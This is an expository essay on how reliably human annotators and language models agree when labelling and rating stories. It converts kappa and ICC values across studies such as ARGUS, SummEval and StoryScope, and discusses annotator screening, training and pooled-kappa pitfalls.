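Of the story studies here, *ARGUS* has the best evidence on how far readers agree, because it used seven annotators. They judged whether each of 620 posts and comments from a Reddit debating forum contained a story, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.40, just short of what Landis and Koch call "moderate". When the researchers grouped the annotators by how well each pair agreed, they got two clusters with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61.

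Kappa was bound to rise somewhat within the groups, because the clustering puts together the annotators who agree most. But with 620 texts, the kappa for any one pair is accurate to within about 0.07, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.61 is too large to be luck, and the annotators did fall into groups.

The differences in strictness were stable too. When the researchers ranked the seven annotators by how often each said "story", the order was the same in the full set of texts and in two random halves of it. Two random orderings of seven people have a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching.

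Differences in strictness alone can produce a kappa like the one in this study. Suppose one reader finds stories in 30 of 100 comments, and another finds them in the same 30 and 30 more. They have the same sense of which comments are more story-like and differ only in how story-like a comment must be to count. They give 70 comments the same label, chance agreement is 0.46, and kappa is 0.44. But if strictness were the whole explanation, annotators with similar thresholds should have agreed almost perfectly, and the kappas inside the clusters were only 0.50 and 0.61. Annotators must also have disagreed often about individual comments, and the published tests don't show how much of that disagreement was interpretation and how much was noise.

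A panel of seven can still give a good measurement when its members disagree. Landis and Koch note that kappa is closely analogous to the intraclass correlation for a single rater. On that basis, a kappa of 0.40 between individuals implies a reliability of about 0.82 for the share of seven annotators who say "story". A second panel of seven similar students would rank the comments much the same way. It would also share the first panel's blind spots, because adding readers only averages out their differences.

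### The same ratings, three different numbers

Other story studies report different coefficients, which makes them difficult to compare. *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, for example, reports two for the same ratings. Its three annotators read 200 very short stories, each retold to fit a changed event. People wrote a quarter of them and three small language models wrote the rest, and the annotators didn't know which were which. They rated each story from 1 to 3 on whether it was logical, whether its events were rationally connected, and whether it was as complete as the original. They also tagged the stages of the plot, from an initial equilibrium through a disruption to a new equilibrium, and a formula turned the number of different stages into a "narrativity" score from 1 to 5.

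The researchers correlated each annotator's ratings with the median of the other two, and rho ranged from 0.17 to 0.53. They also calculated an intraclass correlation for the average of all three annotators, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. Combining readers' ratings raises both figures. Correcting for this gives an estimate of how well two individual readers agree.

| Criterion | Mean rho with the other two | ICC, average of three | Two single readers, from rho | Two single readers, from ICC |
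|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrativity | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Rational | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Logical | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.64 came almost entirely from the number of readers used for each value. On Landis and Koch's scale, the published ICC for narrativity would be "substantial", while the single-reader value of 0.37 would be "fair".

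The same conversion works for other studies that report an ICC for the average of a panel. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* quotes these ICCs for the six criteria in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, the 2022 study in which three crowd workers scored each story. In *ARGUS*, annotators also rated six narrative features from 1 to 5, with three people rating the features of the text and four rating the effects on the reader. The last column gives the number of readers needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80, an arbitrary target applied to every row.

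| Feature | Study | Readers | Published ICC | ICC for one reader | Readers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (clear characters drive the action) | *ARGUS* | 3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Event sequencing | *ARGUS* | 3 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 3 |
| Rational connection | *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Suspense | *ARGUS* | 4 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 7 |
| World making | *ARGUS* | 3 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 7 |
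| Narrativity | *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | 3 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Surprise | *ARGUS* | 4 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Curiosity | *ARGUS* | 4 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Completeness | *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | 3 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 9 |
| Complexity | *Of Human Criteria* | 3 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Relevance | *Of Human Criteria* | 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 13 |
| Engagement | *Of Human Criteria* | 3 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 15 |
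| Logic | *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | 3 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 22 |
| Empathy | *Of Human Criteria* | 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 24 |
| Coherence | *Of Human Criteria* | 3 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Surprise | *Of Human Criteria* | 3 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 31 |

The comparison is still imperfect because the *ARGUS* values measure consistency and the others measure absolute agreement. This makes agreement in *ARGUS* look higher by an unknown amount.

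### Which features readers agree on

In *ARGUS*, readers agreed most on who does what and in which order, which they can point to in the text, and less on suspense, curiosity and surprise, which are their own reactions. Suspense has a higher published ICC than world making (0.72 against 0.65), but nearly all of the difference comes from the fourth reader.

World making, or how far a text builds up a setting, had the lowest ICC of the six features but the best agreement by another measure in the study, the average distance between each rating and the panel's mean. That distance was about a quarter of a point, against 0.6 or more for suspense, curiosity and surprise. Few Reddit comments build a world (8.7% had an average rating of 2.5 or more), so the readers mostly gave low ratings and were rarely far apart. But the comments also differed little from one another on this feature, which lowers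 the ICC. Researchers who report only one of these measures could therefore describe world making as either the most or the least reliable feature in the set.

Features with the same name can differ widely in reliability, as the two rows for surprise show. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37 for the students in *ARGUS* and 0.11 for the crowd workers in the 2022 study. The students had some training in narrative theory, and the two studies defined surprise differently. The students also read comments that ranged from plain arguments to full anecdotes, while the crowd workers compared stories with other stories, and a wider range of texts raises any ICC. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

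Readers in that study agreed less about logic, meaning whether a story contradicts itself, than about any other criterion, even though the text seems like it should provide the answer. In one story, a man named Evan goes to a store to buy a bicycle but has forgotten his money. He keeps looking around, either for "something else he could afford" or for some way of getting home. Two annotators gave the story the top rating for logic. The third gave it the lowest, because a man without money can't afford anything. One of the others had assumed that Evan left behind the large sum for the bicycle and still had his usual cash. The text is ambiguous on this point, so readers' ratings depend on what they assume.

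Agreement on narrativity was better, but the score depends on how many types of stage an annotator tagged, so two annotators who tagged different stages in the same story can get the same score. As with the order of turning points, agreement on the score doesn't show that they agreed about the plot.

The last column of the table is more useful for planning a study than any verbal label. Three trained readers are about enough for agency or the order of events, but about 30 crowd workers would have been needed for surprise.

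## Who the annotators are and how they are trained

Using more readers, such as the 30 crowd workers estimated to be needed for a reliable surprise score, makes a measurement steadier. Whether it is also a better measurement depends on who the readers are and what they saw before they rated the stories.

### How averaging works

Suppose a rating has two parts. One is whatever all the raters in a group see alike in the text, and the other is the rater's own error, unrelated to anyone else's. If the shared part has variance S and the error has variance E, two raters' scores correlate at

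R1 = S / (S + E)

This is the reliability of a single rater. When k raters average their scores, the shared part stays the same and the error variance shrinks to E/k, so the reliability of the average is

Rk = S / (S + E/k) = k × R1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula. If one expert's ratings of the coherence of news summaries have a reliability of 0.559, then 0.559 of the variance is shared and 0.441 is error. Averaging three such experts cuts the error to 0.441 / 3 = 0.147, so the average has a reliability of 0.559 / (0.559 + 0.147) ≈ 0.79. If another three experts of the same kind rated the same summaries, their average should correlate with the first at about 0.79.

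In the derivation, the shared part is whatever the raters have in common, which can include a misreading of the question and need not be coherence.

### Two reliable panels that don't agree

The 0.559 comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which two groups of people rated the same 1,600 summaries, written by 16 computer programs from 100 news articles. One group was three experts, two of whom had written conference papers on summarization and one a senior thesis. The other was workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small paid tasks, and five of them rated each summary. Both groups followed the same instructions and gave scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

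In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculated how reliable each panel was and how well the two panels' averages matched.

| Quality rated | One expert | Average of three experts | One crowdworker | Average of five crowdworkers | Correlation between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.493 | 0.829 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.496 | 0.831 | 0.006 |
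| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.713 | 0.480 | 0.822 | 0.072 |

Either panel would pass most reliability checks, yet expert scores barely predict the crowd's scores for the same summaries. Noise can't explain this, because if both panels had measured the same property, their average coherence scores should have correlated at about √(0.792 × 0.829) ≈ 0.81. Even an unlimited number of crowdworkers would have raised the correlation only from 0.040 to 0.040 / √0.829 ≈ 0.044.

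The two groups evidently understood "coherence" differently. Fabbri and colleagues cite a summary about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, in which the incident "was caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since the repetition reads badly but the facts are right. The crowd gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. The experts gave a clean summary of the same incident 5.0 on everything, while the crowd's averages ranged from 3.4 to 3.8.

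Narayanan also found that the program that wrote a summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' averages, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% by chance. Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers responded to properties that all sixteen summaries of an article shared.

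That can only be a small part of the explanation. For coherence, about 17% of the variation in the crowd's averages is noise, 13% is associated with the article and less than 1% with the program. The remaining 70% or so is agreement among crowdworkers about individual summaries, and nobody has explained it. One possible cause is a clerical error. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article, the scores would still vary by article, but any link to the programs or the experts would disappear. The crowdworkers would still agree with one another, so a researcher who kept only the reliabilities would have no reason to check. This is speculation, and the guard example is slight evidence against it, because the crowd gave the stuttering summary its lowest scores.

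The comparison is also limited because the experts rated in two rounds and the crowd in one, so the panels differ in procedure as well as in skill. Narayanan draws no conclusion about which panel was right. The raters also judged summaries, not stories. A rater can check a summary against its article, which is probably why single experts reached 0.900 on consistency, while a rater judging suspense has nothing to check against. Two groups of story readers could probably disagree with each other at least as easily, but these data don't test that.

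### Recruiting and screening

Many researchers say little about how they kept careless raters out. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a count in which only 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

Researchers who recruit on crowdsourcing sites usually screen workers first by their record. Fabbri and colleagues required at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. *UniSumEval* (2024) required 1,000 tasks and 95%, then added ten comprehension questions modeled on the real work and accepted only people who answered all ten correctly. An approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but not that the person reads closely.

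*LongEval* (2023) compared how well two groups of annotators detect errors in summaries. The researchers planted the errors, so every question had a known answer. MTurk workers with a "Master's" badge and an approval rate above 90% were right 62% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

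Accuracy and agreement rose together here, but agreement was a little higher than accuracy alone would produce. If people's mistakes were independent and the two answers equally common, people who are right 62% of the time would have a kappa of (2 × 0.62 − 1)² ≈ 0.06, and people who are right 90% of the time would reach 0.64. Several people probably made some of the same mistakes, perhaps because some errors were harder to spot than others.

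Researchers can't check annotators with planted questions about suspense, because those questions have no correct answer. They could instead include a story whose last page contradicts its first, or a synopsis with its ending missing, and see which annotators notice.

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write stories and tested whether people preferred its work to that of two other models. To find people to judge these long pieces of creative writing, they hired four freelancers on Upwork, gave them shared practice items, and kept the two who did best on them and wrote the most useful feedback. Both were native English speakers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing. They completed 8 practice items and then independently rated 60 pieces, one in 9.3 hours and the other in 17.0. The annotation cost $750 in total, including $100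 for the two freelancers they didn't keep.

Even so, the two often disagreed. Their quadratic-weighted kappa for the overall score was 0.364, and their scores differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. Two people who picked scores at random, using all five equally often, would differ by 1.6 points on average. Rajendhran and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.538 for the average of the two raters. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.538 / (2 − 0.538) ≈ 0.37 for one rater, so the 0.364 and the 0.538 reflect the same level of agreement.

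The two raters differed by three points on a piece that turned washing dishes into an Arthurian quest. The first gave it a 5 and called it "fun, gripping, and detailed". The second gave it a 2 because it read like a bored dishwasher outlining a fantasy. The screening and practice items had removed people who couldn't do the job, but the remaining two still had different tastes.

Screening can also inflate agreement, because if researchers keep only the people whose practice answers match their own, they select readers who think alike. The seven annotators in *ARGUS* fell into two camps, so a qualification test written by a member of one camp could have raised kappa by excluding the other. Tian and colleagues' 16 annotators had passed a qualification task, so the reported 0.62 describes agreement among readers the researchers had already selected.

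### Training, practice, discussion and adjudication

Researchers have several ways to bring annotators into line, and the order in which they use them determines what an agreement value means.

The four annotators in *CASPER in the Machine* were undergraduate and graduate students, all native English speakers. They studied definitions of eight pairs of character types and the 1985 book by the literary scholar Baruch Hochman that introduced the scheme. They then decided, for example, whether a story's protagonist was dynamic (changes over the story) or static. Kappa was 0.56 overall and ranged from 0.46 for coherent versus incoherent characters to 0.84 for dynamic versus static ones.

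The annotators departed from the final label on only 3% of the characters for coherence, against 9% for dynamism. Coherence still had the lowest kappa because 97% of the protagonists were coherent, and when labels are that skewed, a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa down. The low value therefore doesn't mean that the training failed on coherence.

Practice items are used to check whether annotators understood the training. The annotators compare answers on a few texts and settle on conventions where they differ, for example when one of them treats every setback as a fall. This is legitimate as long as the researchers leave those texts out when they calculate agreement. If the conventions aren't added to the written guidelines, another team may be unable to reproduce the labels.

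Annotators can also discuss and revise their scores after labeling. In the first round of SummEval, the experts' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues then asked each expert to recheck any score that was more than two points from another expert's when the other two were within a point of each other. If there was no clear outlier, all three rechecked their scores. The experts could see one another's scores as they did this, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

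The second round raised agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 without adding raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging would need three or four independent experts to reach 0.71. Part of the gain is arithmetic, because the recheck targeted the largest gaps, which count the most when alpha uses squared distances.

Some of the increase may have been real improvement. An expert who missed an invented fact and sees a colleague's low score for consistency can go back to the article and find the mistake. Coherence and relevance scores usually can't be checked this way, and an expert who gave a 1 and sees two 4s may just raise the score to match. If that expert was the only one who had read closely, the change increases the panel's agreement but makes its scores less accurate. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the setup could pull scores toward the first-round average, and they told the experts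 to remain critical. They also published both agreement values, so readers can judge the effect. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) used a similar second round, with discussion, for ratings two or more points apart.

This also affects the 0.79 calculated earlier for three experts. Narayanan's expert figures come from ratings that had gone through the second round, and the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Three new experts working alone would probably agree with the original three less than 0.79 suggests.

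Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements (as in *CASPER in the Machine*), leaves the first two labels unchanged. For a yes-or-no label, it gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with fewer readings. If each reader is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two agree on 82% of the stories, and the third reads only the other 18%. The final label is right 97% of the time with either method. When the first two readers make the same mistake, the third never sees the story and can't correct it.

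| Step | What annotators see | What it does to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Definitions and worked examples | Can raise it, and a new team with the same materials can test whether it holds |
| Practice items | One another's answers on a few texts | Can raise it on later texts, but the practice texts themselves don't count |
| Independent labeling | The text and the guidelines | This is the stage at which to measure it |
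| Discussion or a second round | One another's labels on the real texts | Raises it, partly by construction |
| Adjudication | The text, and often the two conflicting labels | Leaves it unchanged if researchers measure it on the first two labels |

Researchers should calculate agreement from the labels annotators recorded after training but before seeing each other's answers. If the annotators later revise their labels, researchers can report the second agreement value next to the first, but only the first predicts how well a new group would agree.

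The same problem arises when people check a machine's answer. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built the 1,133 story comparisons in *StoryAlign* by having four language models rank the candidates. People made their own ranking only when the models strongly disagreed, and otherwise verified the models' majority choice. Confirming a ranking doesn't show that a person would have come up with it independently.

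### The case for expert readers

Researchers who study machine-written text moved toward expert annotators as the text improved. Karpinska and colleagues (2021) compared English teachers with MTurk workers as judges of stories. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) reports that the workers struggled to tell machine text from human text even after strict screening, while the teachers did not. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites the study as part of a wider move away from crowdsourcing, along with evidence that MTurk workers judge generated text more by its form than its content. *Art or Artifice?* also cites one 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers were using language models to do their tasks. If so, some of the judgments collected from crowdworkers may come from language models.

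Their own judges were ten lecturers and professors of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with graduate training. The stories were 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, written from the same plots at similar lengths. Three judges read each story without knowing its source and applied 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the story has a subtext. The human stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the machine stories passed between 8.7% and 30.0%, depending on the model. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41 across the tests, and the judges' total scores correlated at 0.69.

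On average, the judges agreed about as much as two people would if they knew which of the four sources each story came from, didn't read it, and answered "yes" at random at the rate the paper reports for that source. On the question about subtext, 89% of the answers for *New Yorker* stories were "yes", compared with 3% to 11% for the models, so these two people would reach a kappa of about 0.65. The real judges reached 0.66. On coherence, the two people would reach 0.28, and the judges reached 0.27. Averaged over all 14 questions, the two people would have a kappa of about 0.40, compared with the judges' 0.41.

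So nearly all of the judges' agreement was about differences between sources. On average, they hardly agreed on which of GPT-4's stories were better than others. The main exception was originality of theme, at 0.66 against an expected 0.43. This low agreement doesn't undermine the finding that the human stories were far ahead, which depends only on differences between sources. But the 0.41 is weak evidence that experts can rank stories of similar quality, which is often what people want an expert for.

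### The case for ordinary readers

If the claim is that machine-written plots bore readers, the relevant judges are the people who would read such stories, and most of them aren't literary agents. Experts may also agree because they learned the same taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues had eight other creative writing experts propose the 14 questions and used *New Yorker* stories as the human examples, so the human stories, the questions and the judges all came from much the same literary world. They chose experts because they were following a method from creativity research that treats the collective judgment of experts in a field as the most valid measure of creativity. Someone who doesn't accept that premise will read the pass rates as a measure of what creative writing programs value.

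In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that experts and ordinary readers want different things from a text. They combined five datasets, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length and how much the emotional tone varies. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most. One group was mainly ordinary readers, whose preferences depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly experts, whose preferences depended more on variety of theme, rhythm and emotional tone.

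The share of comparisons in which readers preferred the machine's text varied enormously across four of the datasets:

| Readers | Human texts | Machine texts | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | A small language model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Five stories by writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
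| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The last column doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the human writers improve from row to row along with the readers' qualifications. The business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. The comparison between the two groups of readers has the same weakness. A model trained on comparisons with *New Yorker* fiction will pick out whatever features set that fiction apart, so some of the difference between "expert" and "ordinary" preferences could be a difference between datasets. Readers still seem to matter, since the literature students were split between the two groups even though they all judged the same collection. Marco and colleagues also cite a study in which ordinary readers often preferred machine-written texts even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare.

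The choice of annotators for story labels should depend on the research question. Finding the point of no return takes someone who knows what the term means, so a trained student is a reasonable choice. Tension ratings measure how readers feel, so an expert who has read many thrillers may be the wrong person to ask. A study that needs both kinds of label can use two panels and report their results separately.

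Testing how far critics and ordinary readers differ requires both groups to rate the same stories. Narayanan checked 13 datasets for this design, and only SummEval allowed a text-by-text comparison. The story dataset from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* did not, because all of its raters came from a single pool.

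## Checking model-assigned story labels against human ones

Some collections are too large for a panel to read. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compares 61,608 stories that average 4,753 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 19,500 hours to read them all, or nearly ten years of full-time work, so a language model assigned the labels and two people checked a small sample.

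### How StoryScope labels its stories

Russell and colleagues took 10,272 human-written short stories from published anthologies and had a model infer a writing prompt from each one. They then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

GPT-5.1 converted 600 stories into structured summaries, compared the versions written from the same prompt, and proposed features that distinguished the sources. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 304 features remained, each a question with a fixed list of answers. Gemini 3 Flash then read every story in full, including those it had written itself, and answered all 304 questions, producing about 18.7 million labels for roughly $1,600.

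The table shows some of the differences these labels produced.

| Label | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story conveys emotion through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

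A classifier that used 257 of the features, none of them about prose style, separated human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. (Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each class, so the less common human stories count as much as the machine ones.) Labels that were mostly noise couldn't have produced that score, but it doesn't show that each label means what its name suggests. Gemini read the full prose. If machine-sounding prose made it more likely to answer that the narrator explains the theme, that mistake would help the classifier.

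Some model-assigned labels look doubtful even before anyone compares them with human ones. Russell and colleagues report that 67% of human stories break the fourth wall and 28% address the reader directly. Yet they define their "Fourth-Wall Breaking" feature as narration that directly addresses the reader. The 67% may come from a looser question elsewhere in their feature list. If it doesn't, the model's answers to nearly the same question differ widely.

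### Two annotators and twelve stories

For the human check, two annotators each answered 240 questions about 12 stories.

| Comparison | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and the model | 91.67% | 0.91 |
| Annotator 2 and the model | 79.86% | 0.77 |
| Average of the two | 85.76% | 0.84 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 76.85% | 0.74 |

The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. Annotator 1 disagreed with the model on 8.3% of the items, annotator 2 disagreed with it on 20.1%, and the annotators disagreed with each other on 23.2%. These rates imply that the annotators agreed with each other against the model on at most 2.7% of the items, or about 6 out of 240. When annotator 2 disagreed with the model, annotator 1 gave the same answer as the model at least 74% of the time.

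We would see this result if the model were an excellent reader and annotator 2 a somewhat careless one, but also if annotator 1 could see the model's labels and changed only the ones that looked wrong. Russell and colleagues don't say who the annotators were, whether they could see the model's labels, or how many of the 12 stories were human-written.

The sample is also small. If the 240 items were independent, the 76.85% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But the items come from only 12 stories, so the real margin is probably wider.

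Neither 79.86% nor 76.85% corresponds to a whole number of items out of 240. Russell and colleagues computed agreement on an "encoded representation" of the answers, and the percentages for all three comparisons would fit a total of 432, so some items may have counted more than once. This makes the limits above approximate.

### Why 0.90 against itself isn't accuracy

Russell and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash five times on the same material. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.90, and the average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.89.

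These values measure repeatability, or how often the model gives the same answer twice. A model that always chose the first answer on the list would have an alpha of 1.00 without reading the story. More realistically, a model that treats every mention of the past as a flashback will make that mistake in all five runs. More runs can average out random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

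Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, had three student coders and GPT-4 rate 15 narrative features as absent, weakly present or strongly present, with ten passages for each feature. GPT-4 repeated its answer 96.5% of the time, but its F1 against the students' majority answer was 0.79, ranging from 1.00 for dialogue to 0.42 for concreteness. The students agreed unanimously on 80% of the passages for dialogue and on none for concreteness.

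Piper and Bagga also counted the model as correct if it matched any of the three students, which raised F1 to 0.95. This criterion is generous because the students disagreed on 57% of the passages. Someone choosing at random among the three possible ratings would match at least one student about half the time.

Repeatability is still worth measuring, because a low value would rule the model out. It also helps interpret annotator 1's agreement with the model in the StoryScope check, which was about as high (0.91) as the model's agreement with another run of itself (0.89).

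### One kappa for many kinds of question

The StoryScope kappas are suspiciously close to the raw percentages: 0.74 beside 76.85%, and 0.77 beside 79.86%. Correcting for chance usually puts kappa well below raw agreement. Russell and colleagues don't publish their chance agreement, but rearranging the kappa formula gives an estimate:

pe = (po − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.7685 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.11

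Because the published values are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.13. The other two comparisons are consistent with the same figure.

We would expect an 11% chance of matching if every question had nine equally common answers, but most of the example questions in the paper have two to five. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, chance agreement is 50%, so 76.85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.54.

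The most likely explanation is that the researchers pooled the answers to all the questions and calculated a single kappa. This is an inference from the published numbers, since the paper doesn't describe the calculation. Suppose two annotators answer ten different questions, each with its own pair of equally common answers, such as "past tense" or "present tense". Chance agreement on any one question is 0.50. In the pooled list there are 20 labels, each making up 5% of the answers, so chance agreement falls to 0.05. The pooled calculation includes combinations that can't occur, such as one annotator answering "past tense" and the other "happy ending", because both annotators are always answering the same question.

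| | Kappa for each question | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who match on 77% of the items | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Annotators who flip coins and match on 50% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

So two people who never read a story can reach a pooled kappa of 0.47, which Landis and Koch would call "moderate".

Pooling questions can also raise kappa when most stories have the same answer to each question. If nearly every story has a climax and hardly any has a talking animal, two people who guess "yes" 90% of the time on the first question and 10% of the time on the second will match on 82% of the items. Across both questions, half of the answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.50 and the pooled kappa is 0.64. The turning points had the same problem, because knowing the usual order of events was enough to get a high pooled rho.

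Chance agreement depends on the categories in use, as *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* points out, so it would be better to calculate it for each feature and average the values. The StoryScope paper doesn't include the data for this, but the table shows the result for several possible averages.

| Average chance agreement within a feature | Annotator 1 and model | Annotator 2 and model | Annotator 1 and annotator 2 |
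|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (implied by the published kappas) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 (five equally common answers) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 (two equally common answers) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Many of the features, such as the one on subplots, are lopsided, so I would guess the truth is closer to the third row than the second. If so, the model's labels would still agree fairly well with both people's, but the human–human value would drop by about 0.10, and the average would still not show which features are unreliable. With 240 items and 304 features, at least 64 features went unchecked, and no feature can have been checked on more than 12 stories.

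### Fourteen features in 200 stories

A later study of the same corpus checked fewer features on more stories. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) examined how similar the five models' stories are after accounting for the shared prompt. To test whether the answer depended on Gemini's labels, Sedaghat Payam recoded 14 features, two from each of seven narrative dimensions. An AI tool suggested preliminary labels, which Sedaghat Payam reviewed against the full stories without seeing the StoryScope values or which model had written each story.

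The table shows how often the reviewed label was identical to StoryScope's in 200 machine-written stories.

| Feature | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Dominant narrative person | 85.5% |
| Clear single climactic event | 79.5% |
| Global arc shape | 77.0% |
| Degree of chronological discontinuity | 62.0% |
| Global chronological structure | 60.5% |
| Institutions as social actors | 59.0% |
| How explicitly the core questions are resolved | 54.8% |
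| Breadth of focalization across characters | 50.5% |
| Main technique for rendering inner life | 35.0% |
| Degree of closure | 34.5% |
| Explicitness of causal links | 29.0% |
| Protagonist's initiative or reactivity | 28.5% |
| How much information the story withholds | 27.6% |
| Range of relationship types | 2.5% |

Agreement averaged 49%, far below the 80% and 92% in the StoryScope check. It was 69.2% on the two binary features and 37.0% on the three ordinal ones.

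The 2.5% exact agreement understates how much the labelers agreed, because the feature lets them tick several types of relationship and exact agreement requires identical sets. If one labeler ticks family, friendship and rivalry, and the other ticks family, friendship, romance and work, that counts as a disagreement. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of options both chose divided by the number either chose, is 2/5 = 0.40. The average Jaccard similarity for this feature was 0.398.

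In some of the other disagreements, Gemini's label was close to the human one but nearer the middle of the scale. Where Sedaghat Payam chose "mostly initiates key actions" for a protagonist, StoryScope often had "mixed initiative and reactivity". Where Sedaghat Payam found causality "predominantly implicit", StoryScope often had a mix of explicit and implicit. A weighted kappa would give partial credit for these near misses, but a lean toward the middle could also make stories look more alike than they are.

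The two checks aren't directly comparable. They cover different features and stories, and one reports pooled kappas while the other reports exact agreement for each feature. The percentages can't be converted to kappas without the frequency of each answer. For example, 85.5% agreement on narrative person would be less impressive if almost all the stories were in the third person. StoryScope had two annotators, so the model's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. Sedaghat Payam worked alone from AI-assisted labels, so some of the disagreement may come from one person's reading habits or from the other AI tool's mistakes. The study doesn't claim that the new labels are better.

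Even so, a gap of about 30 points or more is large. A plausible explanation is that StoryScope's single average combines features on which two labelers nearly always agree, such as narrative person, with others on which they match less than a third of the time.

### Did the new labels change the result?

Sedaghat Payam's main measure compares two distances. One is how much two models' stories differ when they were written from the same prompt (D_same), and the other is how much they differ when the prompts are different but similar (D_matched):

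convergence index = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

An index of 0.40 means that stories from the same prompt are 40% closer together than stories from similar prompts. For the full set of machine stories and 213 features, it was 0.406. With the 14 recoded features, it was 0.187. Those two values differ in sample, features and method of averaging, so Sedaghat Payam also calculated the index from StoryScope's labels for the same 14 features and the same prompts:

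| | StoryScope's labels | Reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, same prompt | 0.138 | 0.320 |
| Average distance, similar prompt | 0.253 | 0.404 |
| Convergence index | 0.380 | 0.187 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.259 to 0.486 | 0.137 to 0.239 |

(The index is an average over 40 prompts, so it differs slightly from what the average distances give.)

With the reviewed labels, the main result had the same direction but was half as large. Only perspective and social networks had confidence intervals entirely above zero, and the estimates for events and revelation were slightly negative.

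We can't tell from this which labels are more accurate. Random labeling errors make all stories look more different, which raises both distances and lowers the index, so noisier human labels could explain the drop. But a model that gives too many stories the same middling answer would make them look too similar, which would fit StoryScope's much smaller distances. The recoding also covered only machine-written stories, so it doesn't directly test whether StoryScope's differences between human and machine stories would shrink with human labels.

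### A different measure for each type of label

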